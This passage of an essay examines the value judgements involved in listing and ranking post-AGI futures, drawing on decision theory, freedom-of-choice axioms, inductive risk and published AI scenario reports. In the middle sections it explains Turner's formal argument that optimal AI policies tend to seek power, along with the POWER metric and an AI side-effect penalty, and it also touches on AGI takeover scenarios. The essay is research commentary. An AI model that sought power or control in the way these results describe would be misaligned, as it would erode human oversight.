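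Adding detail doesn't make the count neutral either. Suppose the archivist adds a fourth feature, whether governments are at war with one another. This applies only to the four futures with many governments, so it splits those into eight and leaves the other four unchanged. The threshold now reduces twelve futures to four, and her loss rises from 1 bit to 1.58, even though she has only described the removed futures in more detail and learned nothing new about the threshold.

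A better version of the reply gives the board the reasoning instead of a list. The analyst explains how the first country with AGI would conquer the rest, and board members then choose the features by asking about whatever matters to them. This works as long as her reasoning covers what they ask. The nationalist will learn a lot from a model of armies and supply lines, but it probably won't help the board member who worries about Church schools, because the analyst chose what to model before anyone asked.

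### A real list of 73 futures

*60+ Possible Futures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists 73 short scenarios, 22 without AGI and 51 with it, and sorts each group under four headings. Its author invited readers to suggest more, and offered to add any scenario that didn't substantially overlap with an existing one and that he thought had at least a 0.01% chance of happening.

Once somebody builds AGI, the 22 futures are no longer possible. If each entry in the list counts as a separate kind of future, the loss is about 0.52 bits. If each heading counts as a kind, the loss is 1 bit, because the number of headings falls from eight to four. If the kinds are "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out", nothing is lost, because the list has futures of both kinds on each side of the threshold.

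The entries show which futures the author and his readers thought worth distinguishing. In two of them, an AGI kills everyone and turns their atoms into paperclips, and the only difference is whether the AGI is conscious and can enjoy the paperclips. The American and Chinese governments each have an entry in which they rule the world through AGI, but India's does not. One reader proposed an AGI that transcends physical reality and leaves people alone. Whether this is a different future from an existing entry, in which the AGI leaves for a distant galaxy, depends on whether anyone cares where the AGI goes. The author first treated the two as the same, but added the proposal separately after someone else suggested something similar.

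The headings also reflect what matters to the author. Under "things are somewhat normal" he includes a future in which a small group invents AGI, becomes all-powerful and rules the world. That placement makes sense if the important questions are whether humans survive and remain recognisably human, but someone who cares about who can remove a government would hardly call that future normal.

The analyst couldn't sort this list by form of government. In the entry "Human retirement", for example, AGI does all the work and people share the products fairly, but she can't tell whether they hold elections. The author may well have thought this didn't matter much, and for his purposes he could be right.

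The entries on the list overlap, so it isn't strictly a partition. For example, AGI could arrive gradually and everybody could also have a personal AI assistant. One commenter rated the assistants "close to 100% certain" and four other entries "borderline certain", which can only be right if several entries can come true together. Another called the entries stereotypes and expected a hybrid of them. The author had asked readers how much probability they put on each future, but because the entries overlap, the answers needn't add up to 100%.

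Most entries required only a judgement about what was worth describing, but a few also require a judgement about what is good. In one, AGI gives humanity "its best possible future, whatever that may mean". Nobody can tell whether that future remains open without first deciding what would be best, so the critic is right about this entry.

### Ranking sets of options by counting them

Economists have a formal literature on how much freedom of choice different sets of options offer. The best-known result is by Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They proposed three axioms:

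- Any two sets with only one option each offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that only one ranking satisfies all three, and that it ranks sets by the number of options in them.

The analyst's four forms of government can illustrate the short proof. By the first axiom, elections alone offer as much freedom as the machine-backed ruler alone. By the third axiom, adding party rule to each preserves the tie, so {elections, party rule} ties with {ruler, party rule}. Party rule alone also ties with a federation alone, so adding the ruler to each means {ruler, party rule} ties with {ruler, federation}. Hence {elections, party rule} ties with {ruler, federation}, and the same steps work for any two sets of equal size. When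 the sizes differ, the larger set offers more freedom by the second axiom.

The axioms don't depend on which options are good, but they also don't account for how similar the options are. Suppose one option is an elected government with 500 seats in parliament and another is one with 501. Under the axioms, a set containing only the 500-seat parliament offers as much freedom as a set containing only party rule. If we add the 501-seat parliament to both sets, they still tie, so a choice between two nearly identical parliaments offers exactly as much freedom as a choice between party rule and elections. This absurd result follows from the third axiom, which treats a new option as equally valuable whatever else is in the set. Pattanaik and Xu themselves thought that simple counting was too naive. Fixing it requires judging how different two options are, so the analyst must again choose a partition.

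The economist Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom instead. He imagined two cases, one in which he could only walk home from the office and one in which he could only hop home on one leg. He would much rather walk, so he thought it absurd to say that the two cases offer equal freedom because each contains one option.

One compromise is to count an extra option only if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything already in the set. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had shown in 1982 that this rule is inconsistent with the first axiom. Every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, so {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}. By the first axiom, {hop} offers the same freedom as {walk}. But no reasonable person would prefer hopping to walking, so adding hopping to {walk} makes no difference, and {walk} offers the same freedom as {walk, hop}. Together, these comparisons imply that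 {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself, which is impossible.

So a measure of freedom must either ignore what people want, as counting does, or give up the idea that all single options are equal. Sen does the second, which brings in a ranking, but the analyst doesn't have to supply it. She can report as a fact about people that they prefer walking to hopping, even if she prefers hopping herself.

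### Reachability and POWER

Unlike a count of options, a graph shows how the world can get from one state to another. Each dot is a state the world could be in, and an arrow runs from one dot to another if the world can make that move in a single step. A state is reachable if a chain of arrows leads to it from the current state. Crossing a capability threshold adds or deletes arrows, and two people with the same graph will agree on which states the threshold has made unreachable.

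They may disagree about how to draw the graph, since choosing the dots again means choosing a partition. Reachability also treats every chance above zero alike. In the Pólya urn, a tiny red share was still reachable after nine early reds, but knowing that isn't much use for planning.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take more account of what an agent could get out of the states it can reach. They wanted to know whether AI systems with many different goals would all tend to seek power, so they needed a definition of power that didn't assume any particular goal. They represent a goal as a reward function *R*, which gives each state a score. *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward that an agent starting in state *s* could collect, if a reward one step later counts only *γ* times as much, with *γ* between 0 and 1. Their measure, which they call POWER,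 averages over many goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent receives whatever it does. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of the only state it can be in. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. An agent that can visit a second state but can't stay there has a POWER of about 0.58 if it is very patient.

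With *n* states to settle in, the average best reward is *n*/(*n* + 1). If someone can pick any of the available futures, their POWER is 8/9, or about 0.89, with the eight futures before the conquest, and 4/5, or 0.8, with the four after it. The threshold therefore halves the number of detailed futures but reduces the average attainable value by only 10%.

Those figures assume that the goals distinguish all eight futures. If the goals are only about the number of governments, POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If they are only about welfare and revisability, it stays at 4/5. Choosing a distribution of goals therefore includes choosing a partition. The problem of the two parliaments also returns, because an agent's POWER in a dead end would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 if someone split that dead end into two almost identical states and gave each its own random reward.

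A distribution can also favour particular outcomes. The conquest takes POWER from 1 to 0 if every goal in the distribution rewards only a world with many governments, but leaves it at 1 if every goal rewards only a single world state. Turner and colleagues point out that even their dead end has the highest POWER under a distribution that rewards only being there.

They respond by taking a distribution of goals, swapping which states get which rewards in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting distributions give one state more POWER than another. Consider a goal that rewards exactly one state, and compare the dead end with a place that leads to two states. The dead end has more POWER under the one goal that rewards it, the other place has more under two goals, and the rest are ties. More generally, if one state has all the options of another under different names, and perhaps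 some extra ones, at least as many distributions favour it as favour the other, because each distribution that favours the second state has a swapped partner that favours the first.

The vote counts every swapped version once, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be much more likely in practice than others. Real people's goals aren't spread evenly over everything they could want, and hardly anyone wants the world to be a dead end. An analyst who uses POWER for an actual society should probably survey what its members want. That would be descriptive research, although she would have to decide whose goals to include.

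A lemma in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), doesn't depend on the distribution. If an agent can get from state A to state B with certainty, it can achieve at least as high an average reward starting from A as from B, whatever its goal, because it can always go to B first and carry on from there. Like the earlier point that removing more futures never leaves more kinds, this lets an analyst compare some situations without knowing what anyone wants. Neither result helps when each situation has something the other lacks.

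POWER is also defined for a single agent that always acts optimally, whereas humanity is many agents who often don't. When a ruler with a machine army takes over, her POWER may rise while almost everyone else's falls sharply. The question "Which futures remain?" then has different answers for her and for her subjects, so the analyst has to name the actor, as with feasibility.

### A bucket of water

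The analyst has to say which futures count as different. Claims that a change is reversible raise the same problem, because undoing a change means returning to a state that counts as the same. Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket at the edge holds water with a slightly different mix of salts from the pool's. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through and kick the bucket into the pool.

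If people care only about having roughly that much water, the robot can undo the kick by refilling the bucket. If someone had balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, undoing it takes a lot of work. And if the water came from the last bath somebody's beloved husband took before he died, nothing can undo it. The physical event is the same in all three cases. Armstrong adds that almost every action is irreversible in its exact details, so a robot that avoided every change that would be a disaster under some possible goal could never do anything.

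England abolished its monarchy in 1649 and restored it in 1660. The change was reversible for anyone who wanted a king, but not for anyone who wanted Charles I, who had been executed.

Turner disagreed in the comments, arguing that his own method for limiting an AI's side effects works without settling what counts as reversible. It penalises actions for changing the AI's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Kicking the bucket would change its ability to achieve most of them, so the robot would walk round it. Armstrong replied that sometimes the robot ought to kick the bucket, and that only human preferences distinguish those cases from the rest.

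Another reader suggested that most goals don't depend on particular molecules. For those goals, the loss is roughly the cost of mixing the same water again, so a method like Turner's would protect an expensive mixture more than a cheap one without using any information about people. This works for the factory but not for the widow, whose water was free and can't be replaced.

Donald Hobson, also in the comments, proposed counting a difference as significant if it has large, predictable consequences. If the wrong salts would make a nuclear reactor explode, the robot should leave the bucket alone. Physicists make a similar choice when they measure entropy, which depends on which arrangements of molecules they count as the same. They can base that choice on what they can measure and control, so a partition doesn't have to depend on anyone's preferences about the future. But Hobson's rule would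 still let the robot kick the widow's bucket, because her grief wouldn't have consequences on that scale.

The discussion ended closer to agreement than it began. One commenter thought that a measure of impact could use some information about preferences, as long as it didn't need a full account of human values. Armstrong agreed, and said that people with very different values can agree on what counts as a low impact. The same seems true for the analyst. To say whether a country could restore its elections thirty years after a coup, she has to know whether people would count a new constitution with the same voting rules as a restoration. She can ask them without taking a view on whether they should want their elections back.

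### Humanity's potential

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines humanity's long-term potential as the set of all futures that remain open to us. An existential catastrophe destroys that potential. He sorts these catastrophes by what they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation that can't recover from a terrible state.

The set of futures that remain possible is descriptive, at least once someone has specified how finely to divide it. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum post, quotes Ord's explanation that potential is about what humanity can achieve through everyone's combined actions. This standard is generous because it ignores the difficulty of getting everyone to cooperate. Taken literally, it even assumes that the ageless ruler who will never restore elections would cooperate.

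The set of possible futures isn't enough to determine how much potential humanity has lost. It includes futures full of genocide and torture, which human extinction would also rule out, and losing a possible future isn't bad in itself. Ord deliberately leaves open how the set determines humanity's potential, but he mentions two approaches in a note. One uses the value of the best future still possible. The other accounts for how hard each future is to achieve, for instance by using the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy.

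Both approaches require a fairly detailed ranking of futures. Suppose two board members both score the best future with many governments at 100. One scores the best future under a world state at 90, so for her the conquest destroys 10% of humanity's potential. The other scores it at 5, so for him the conquest destroys 95% and is an existential catastrophe. They agree about which futures are left. Both can use Ord's definition because it lets them insert their own moral views, but they will get different answers.

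People can also partition futures by value, but applying such a partition requires a view of which futures are better. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses a claim it calls Dichotomy, that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some specific, very high value. *No easy eutopia* examines what fraction of achievable futures live up to most of humanity's potential, and describes a view on which only a narrow range do.

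In the eight-future example, a future could count as great if at least two of its three features are as they should be. Someone who favours many governments, high welfare and revisable institutions then starts with four great futures and has one left after the conquest. Someone who agrees about welfare and institutions but favours a world state also starts with four, and has three left. Reversing the preference about governments therefore changes the number left from one to three, although it made no difference to the nationalist's count.

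In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Hilary Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, rather than of its potential. This definition also requires a ranking of futures, along with probabilities, and she shows that it matters a great deal whose probabilities are used.

In her example, a dictatorship takes over the world. The public has good reason to expect a successful revolt, but AI has secretly made the regime permanent, and only the inner circle knows. If the public gives a revolt a 90% chance of success, a free future is worth 100, and permanent dictatorship is worth 0, the same as extinction, then the expected value of the future by the public's probabilities is 90. It drops to 0 when somebody leaks the truth. The leak is therefore the catastrophe if we define a catastrophe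 as whatever lowers expected value once people take it into account as evidence.

Greaves would rather say that the leak reveals a catastrophe but isn't one itself. She suggests asking what would happen if the leak occurred, while remembering that a leak can't cause a regime to be permanent. The expected value then stays at 90. The other solution is to use objective chances instead of anyone's evidence, much as Finnveden and colleagues do with their well-informed observer. The chance of a free future then collapses when the dictators take over, years before the public finds out.

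## Value judgements in choosing scenarios and weighing evidence

After sorting futures into kinds, the analyst still has to decide which kinds to report. Her evidence about life after AGI will always be incomplete, so she has to decide whether to include doubtful futures. She also has room for only a few scenarios, so she has to choose among them. Her view of which futures are better could influence both decisions, even if it didn't influence her categories.

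### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't keep value judgements out of their work. They have to accept or reject hypotheses that no amount of evidence can make certain. So they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a machine is stamping out sound belt buckles. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

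Suppose the analyst is considering the claim that a president with an automated army could abolish elections in a rich democracy. If she reports this danger and it isn't real, the board wastes money on it. If she leaves it out and it is real, the board will be unprepared. Call the cost of a false alarm *F*, the cost of a missed danger *M*, and her credence in the claim *p*. Reporting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving it out has an expected cost of *pM*. Reporting is therefore better when

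*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she should report the claim at any credence above 10%. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed danger, perhaps because it would set the public against a harmless army, she should report the claim only at a credence above 90%.

Two analysts who agree about all the evidence can still give the board different lists. Suppose both give the claim a credence of 20%. The first fears missing a danger. For her, leaving the claim out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and reporting it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so she reports it. The second fears false alarms. For him, reporting the claim has an expected loss of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and leaving it out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so he leaves it out.

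This takes more than the weak kind of deciding, because the analysts have to judge how bad one outcome is compared with another. An analyst who would welcome the president's coup might see no harm in failing to warn of it. His *M* is zero, so the threshold rises to 100%, and he will leave the coup off his list whatever the evidence. Two analysts with opposite politics can still write the same four entries, but only if they also agree on how much evidence an entry needs.

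The analyst can, however, ask the board how bad each mistake would be and use its ranking instead of her own, as an engineer uses the safety margin a client specifies.

According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several AI companies faced a decision of this kind in 2025, when their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added safeguards before releasing the models, without waiting for proof that the models could do this, presumably because a missed danger could have killed a great many people.

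The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the problem arises well before anyone accepts a final conclusion. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Somebody had to decide how to classify each borderline slide. Classifying too many as cancer would lead to needless regulation, and classifying too few would leave people exposed to a poison.

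In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough (an indirect role) but may not serve as reasons to believe the claim itself (a direct role). An analyst's fear of dictators can justify reporting the risk of a coup at a probability of 20% instead of waiting for 50%, but it can't justify raising her credence from 5% to 20%. The rule is sensible, but an outsider may find it hard to tell whether the analyst has lowered her threshold for reporting or raised her credence.

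### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) by denying that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can state how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. He added that people use the same scientific claim for many purposes, and errors are more serious for some purposes than for others, so scientists have no single threshold to apply. On this view, both analysts should write "20%". Finnveden and colleagues did much the same when they gave a credence of at least 20% that trillion-year stability is feasible, instead of declaring it feasible or infeasible.

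Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who says the probability is 20% has to accept the hypothesis that it is 20%, which again requires a value judgement. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an analyst can have a degree of confidence without first accepting a hypothesis about it, and few decisions will depend on whether her figure should have been 19% or 21%.

Classifying ambiguous evidence, as in Douglas's rat liver example, causes more trouble. Suppose the analyst bases her figure on past attempts by presidents to abolish elections. She finds 20 clear attempts, of which three succeeded, and five unclear episodes that were successes if they were attempts at all. Without the unclear episodes, the success rate is 3/20, or 15%. With them it is 8/25, or 32%. If the board wants to hear about anything above 25%, whether she reports the coup depends on how she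 classifies those five episodes. She could give both figures, but ten such decisions could produce up to 1,024 figures.

Jeffrey's reply also requires defensible probabilities, which are hard to find for events after AGI. Even an analyst who had a probability for every future would have to stop listing them somewhere. The list of 73 futures has a cutoff of a 0.01% chance. Choosing that cutoff by Rudner's reasoning would have meant judging that missing a real possibility was 9,999 times as bad as including an idle one.

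### Betz's reply: hedge

Gregor Betz offers a different solution in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013). He accepts that scientists have to assert things, but argues that they can choose what to assert. They can weaken a doubtful claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, for example by adding a range, stating an assumption, or saying only that something is possible. The result should be as secure as the everyday facts that everyone relies on when making decisions. People assert that humans need oxygen, for example, without first weighing the consequences of being wrong.

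The threshold formula shows why this might work. At a credence of 20%, the two analysts disagree about whether to report the claim. But if they weaken the claim until they are 99.9% sure of it, it passes the threshold of anyone who thinks a false report is less than 999 times as bad as a missing one. Differences in people's values then no longer affect what goes in the report.

Claims about possibility suit this method well. An analyst may doubt that a president could abolish elections, yet be almost certain that nobody has shown he couldn't. She can report this and put the scenario in Betz's separate category for undecided scenarios.

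One objection is that somebody has to decide which doubts are reasonable. A credence of 99.9% is enough for a claim about next year's harvest, but not for the claim that an experiment won't destroy the Earth. Betz can answer that most reports don't involve such high stakes, and that an analyst who faces them can hedge further. This answer is weaker for reports on AGI, because the possible outcomes include human extinction.

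The more serious problem is that a heavily hedged claim may be uninformative. "Nobody has shown that a president couldn't do it" doesn't help the board decide whether to spend money on stopping him. The same is true of countless other futures, including most far-fetched ones, so the analyst still has to choose which of these almost certainly true claims to include.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, hedge in roughly Betz's way. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they ask how AI might develop from human level to artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which they mean a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They write in the abstract that nobody can rule out continued acceleration over the next few years. In the main text, they add that progress under current methods may "equally" reach its limits by the end of the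 decade. Both claims are cautious enough for almost any reader to accept, but hedging them did not settle which deserved more attention. Only the first is in the abstract, where more people will see it.

### The emissions scenarios of 2000

*Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006) describes the greenhouse gas emissions scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000 for the coming century. The scenarios included tables of future emissions for each region because climate modellers needed figures to put into their models. Some combinations, such as fast growth in both population and income per head, looked less likely than others, but the IPCC gave no likelihoods and treated all the scenarios as "equally sound".

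With these scenarios, the panel projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C from 1990 to 2100, whereas the top of its previous range had been 3.5 °C. The increase seems to have come from combining a new high-emissions scenario with the same high estimate of how strongly the climate responds. According to Ha-Duong, it owed little to new climate science. Readers who saw only the two ranges could easily have thought that scientists had discovered something alarming about the climate.

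The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that people would supply the missing probabilities themselves, by either picking a scenario arbitrarily or treating all scenarios as equally likely. Other researchers soon published estimates. One team put the 90% range at 1.1 to 4.5 °C, and another at 1.7 to 4.9 °C.

An example illustrates Schneider's worry. Someone who spread probability evenly over the IPCC's range would put the chance of warming above 4.9 °C at about 20%, because that part of the range covers 0.9 of its 4.4 degrees. The second team's estimate implies a chance of about 5%, if the chances of warming above and below its range are equal. A coastal city that thinks an unprepared flood is nine times as bad as an unnecessary sea wall would build for warming above 4.9 °C if the chance exceeded 10%. It would therefore build on the first figure but not on the second. By not giving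 likelihoods, the IPCC could have determined whether the city built, even though it hadn't told the city to build anything.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that nobody could scientifically determine the likelihood of events so far ahead. The lead authors said that no method of assigning probabilities to a hundred-year climate forecast was widely enough accepted to pass the panel's review. This reason rests on a discipline's standards of proof, so a coal lobbyist and a Greenpeace campaigner who respected those standards could both have left out the probabilities.

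Another of the panel's choices came from its client, whose terms of reference excluded new policies against climate change from the scenarios so that governments could see what might happen without them. Someone who thought such policies wasted money could have followed that instruction just as well as someone who wanted more of them.

Companies have also refused to give probabilities. Ha-Duong quotes Adam Kahane of Shell, an oil company well known for its scenarios, giving three reasons. Shell wrote scenarios of roughly equal plausibility so that managers wouldn't dismiss any of them. Any single scenario had an infinitesimal chance of coming true, because so many variations were possible. And people tended to seize on the numbers and ignore the ideas.

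Two of these reasons concern what managers will do with a document. The other is sound arithmetic, but it applies only to a fully detailed scenario. A story about a president who abolishes elections on a Tuesday in March has practically no chance of coming true, while the kind of future it represents might have a 20% chance. Shell could have given probabilities to kinds of future if it had defined the boundaries between them.

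#### A ceiling instead of a probability

Ha-Duong suggests a compromise based on possibility theory, a branch of mathematics that gives each future a possibility level between 0 and 1. He treats this level as an upper limit on the future's probability, so a level of 0.3 means the probability is at most 30% and might be zero. At least one future must have a level of 1, which means only that nothing counts against it. A set of futures takes the level of its most possible member, so adding more far-fetched stories doesn't make the set more credible.

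He also advises on how far-fetched the extreme scenarios should be. Experts want them to provoke thought without being so odd that readers dismiss them. With three scenarios, he would cap the level of each extreme one at about 1/3. A lower cap would imply that the scenario was less likely than an even three-way split, and a higher one would make it tamer than necessary. This rule comes from a theory of how to hold a client's attention, not from any view about which future would be best.

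A ceiling on an outcome's probability can help with the inductive-risk problem, but only by showing that the risk is low enough to ignore. If the coastal city acts on risks of 10% or more and the ceiling for extreme warming is 8%, it can safely ignore that outcome. If the ceiling is 33%, the true probability could be on either side of the threshold, so the city still doesn't know whether to act.

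### Four speeds of AI progress

AI scenario writers face the same choices today. One way to tell whether a choice came from a writer's preferences is to ask whether someone with the opposite preferences, but the same training and client, would also have made it.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) distinguish four scenarios by the speed of AI progress, which could stall, slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate. Their paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describes all four as plausible on current evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* draws on this work for its account of what AI might be able to do by 2030.

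Someone who wants faster AI and someone who fears it could both use these categories. The four also cover nearly every case, since progress must follow one of them unless it reverses. This makes the list much less likely to miss a case than a collection of stories, but it leaves out who will control the technology and whether elections will survive. The choice to classify futures by speed reflects both a discipline, since speed is a natural choice for people who measure technology, and the needs of the OECD's client, governments making policy, which have to know how soon to act.

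The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, but Bengio and colleagues say they want to help governments with an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. These are Rudner's two kinds of error. The report describes both but doesn't say how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed danger, so it leaves that judgement to governments.

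It can't leave everything to them. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. After consulting widely, the writers narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explain that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that a United Nations panel will consider broader concerns. This division of labour is meant to suit the client, but a minister whose main worry is data centres' water use will need another source.

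The word "risk" also implies a ranking, because it treats some outcomes as bad, but almost everyone ranks a world with fewer biological attacks above one with more. Britain's Government Office for Science states its client's need openly in *AI Scenarios 2030*. It wants departments to use the scenarios as a shared baseline so that their thinking about AI is consistent.

### Five scenarios from 512 combinations

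The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises policymakers, has published an unusually full account of how it chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI*. The scenarios, each with two endings, differ mainly in whether AI research is automated quickly and whether one actor dominates. In one, AI hits technical limits, and in another, a few companies come to control it. The other three cover diplomacy, an arms race and a rapid take-off.

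CFG started with 25 factors that could change important policy decisions. It kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another as causes, such as whether anyone finds a reliable method of aligning AI and whether a broad group of countries agrees to restrict the most powerful models. It treated each factor as a yes/no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Then it threw out those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

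Each of those three filters requires a different judgement. Logic and definitions determine whether a combination is inconsistent. Judging a combination too implausible to keep requires a threshold, and therefore involves inductive risk. Judging it irrelevant depends on what the reader needs to know. CFG says that a discarded combination often failed in more than one way, so it can be hard to tell which judgement removed it.

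Even the filter for inconsistency can remove a real possibility. CFG ruled out scenarios that combine a clear front-runner (a developer at least a year ahead of all others) with an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there is an international agreement. These conflict if the front-runner is American but not if it is Chinese, because no American developer is then a year ahead of China. The rule therefore discards a future in which a Chinese company is far ahead, apparently because the factor's name, "Narrow US AI leadership margin over China", implies that America leads.

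The table shows where some of the other choices seem to have come from.

| Choice | CFG's reason | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| No arms race without automated AI research | Governments wouldn't see enough at stake | A judgement of fact |
| No powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy | The client's need, and a ranking |
| Public backlash is not a core factor | It works by changing other factors | Discipline |
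| No likelihoods | Readers should think about every path | The client's need |
| About ten storylines | More would overwhelm readers | The client's need |
| No one from industry in the expert group | Independence from commercial interests | Discipline |

The choice about open models has the most to do with values. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, and says it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policymakers. This rule involves two of the nine factors and covers 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter.

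Leaving out the harmless version makes sense if a missed danger is much worse than a missed benefit. But a minister considering a ban on open models also needs to know what would be lost if nobody was going to misuse them. Someone who cared most about free access to technology would probably have kept the harmless version and might have dropped the other. CFG says elsewhere that open models help innovation and prevent concentrations of power. In one of its endings they flourish peacefully, though these are older models or small ones that run on a phone.

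Agreement between sets of scenarios is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people often work on several. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who wrote for the OECD, also contributed to CFG's scenarios. Tom Davidson and Anson Ho gave CFG feedback and were in the writing group for the Safety Report. If these contributors have overlooked the same thing, comparing the documents won't reveal it.

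### Assuming that alignment is solved

*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves AI. For all four, Genewein and colleagues assume that people will solve alignment well enough. They say this is "by no means a given" and that they assume it to keep the report's scope clear.

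Physicists ignore air resistance for a similar reason, and the choice seems to reflect the habits of a discipline. Someone who thinks alignment is hopeless could also set aside the risk of failure in order to study how fast the technology might move. But this assumption affects the answer because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system for research, so a failure to align AI could slow progress. A reader who treats the four routes as a forecast has to add that possibility back.

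The report also lists regulation, deliberate slowdown and public backlash among the "frictions" on the way to ASI. The word suggests that AI would keep advancing if people didn't interfere. A campaigner for a pause would describe the same events as steering, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that governance can steer AI development as well as slow it. Calling a law a friction might lead a reader to think of it as an obstacle to remove, even though the label doesn't change how long the law would delay a new model.

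"Progress" also needs care because Genewein and colleagues use it in two senses. They mostly mean measurable gains in what AI can do, which someone can measure even if they oppose them. When they discuss society, they also mean developments that promote human flourishing and dignity. Whether AI will bring that kind of progress depends on what flourishing is. They leave the measurement of social progress outside their scope, so their four routes don't rely on a definition of flourishing.

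### The missing revolt

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, complains that people in AI scenarios resist too little. He mainly criticizes two accounts from 2025, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues, in which humanity loses control of its affairs gradually rather than in a sudden takeover. In these accounts, machines replace workers, then officials, and institutions slowly stop serving people. According to Jedlička, both describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process, such as strikes, new political movements or riots.

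He blames a lack of social science, not the writers' politics. In his view, they rely on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. They borrow from theories of social systems but make little use of theories of conflict. If he is right, the omission of a revolt against AI reflects the writers' training. Whether they hoped for a revolt or feared one, they would have reason to include it, but they might overlook it after years of studying computers.

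Jedlička's historical examples support his argument less than he suggests. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. These cases show that people resist machines that threaten their living, but not that resistance changes where the technology ends up, and he concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which demanded rules to protect writers from AI, is a better example. He also notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

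Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolution but, as Jedlička reports, they assume that security forces equipped with AI would keep it in check. That is a claim about what armies and police will be able to do, and he could be right that it deserves more than a brief mention. The analyst's scenario of a machine-backed ruler depends on the same claim. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a revolt could succeed against such a ruler, whether she should list that future again depends on whether it would be worse to give the board false hope or to let it give up on a country that could still have freed itself.

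## Forecasting what people will choose, and forecasts that change the choice

Whether anyone revolts against the machine-backed ruler depends partly on what her subjects want. The analyst can treat those wants as facts and try to predict them without sharing them, as a pollster can forecast a win for a party he opposes.

### Hanson's baseline

The economist Robin Hanson wrote an unusually detailed forecast of this kind in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulation, a copy of somebody's scanned brain that runs on a computer. As Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016) describes the book, ems can do anything people can do, much more cheaply, so they take over the work and live at subsistence level. Most of them run so fast that they live through about a thousand years in two ordinary ones. Hanson applies standard theory and current trends to predict how they would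 work, love and organise themselves.

Hanson leaves evaluation for later. He argues that people should start with a "no-action baseline", an account of what is likely to happen if they do nothing, and then use it to analyse what they might change. He says his book offers only the beginnings of that analysis. The Institute's reviewer asks whether this is the future we want, a fair question, but not one Hanson set out to answer. Hanson also warns readers about their first reactions, since people in the past would have been just as horrified by how we live now.

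"Doing nothing" is only clear once somebody says who is doing nothing. GO-Science left intervention by the British government out of its AI scenarios so that departments could test policies against them. Companies, voters and foreign governments can still act in those scenarios. In Hanson's baseline, "we" seems to include everyone who might regulate ems. But if workers facing zero wages would predictably vote to ban ems, a forecast of what people will choose should include the ban. A baseline without the ban isn't a prediction, though it is still useful for comparison.

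### Two per cent of the pages

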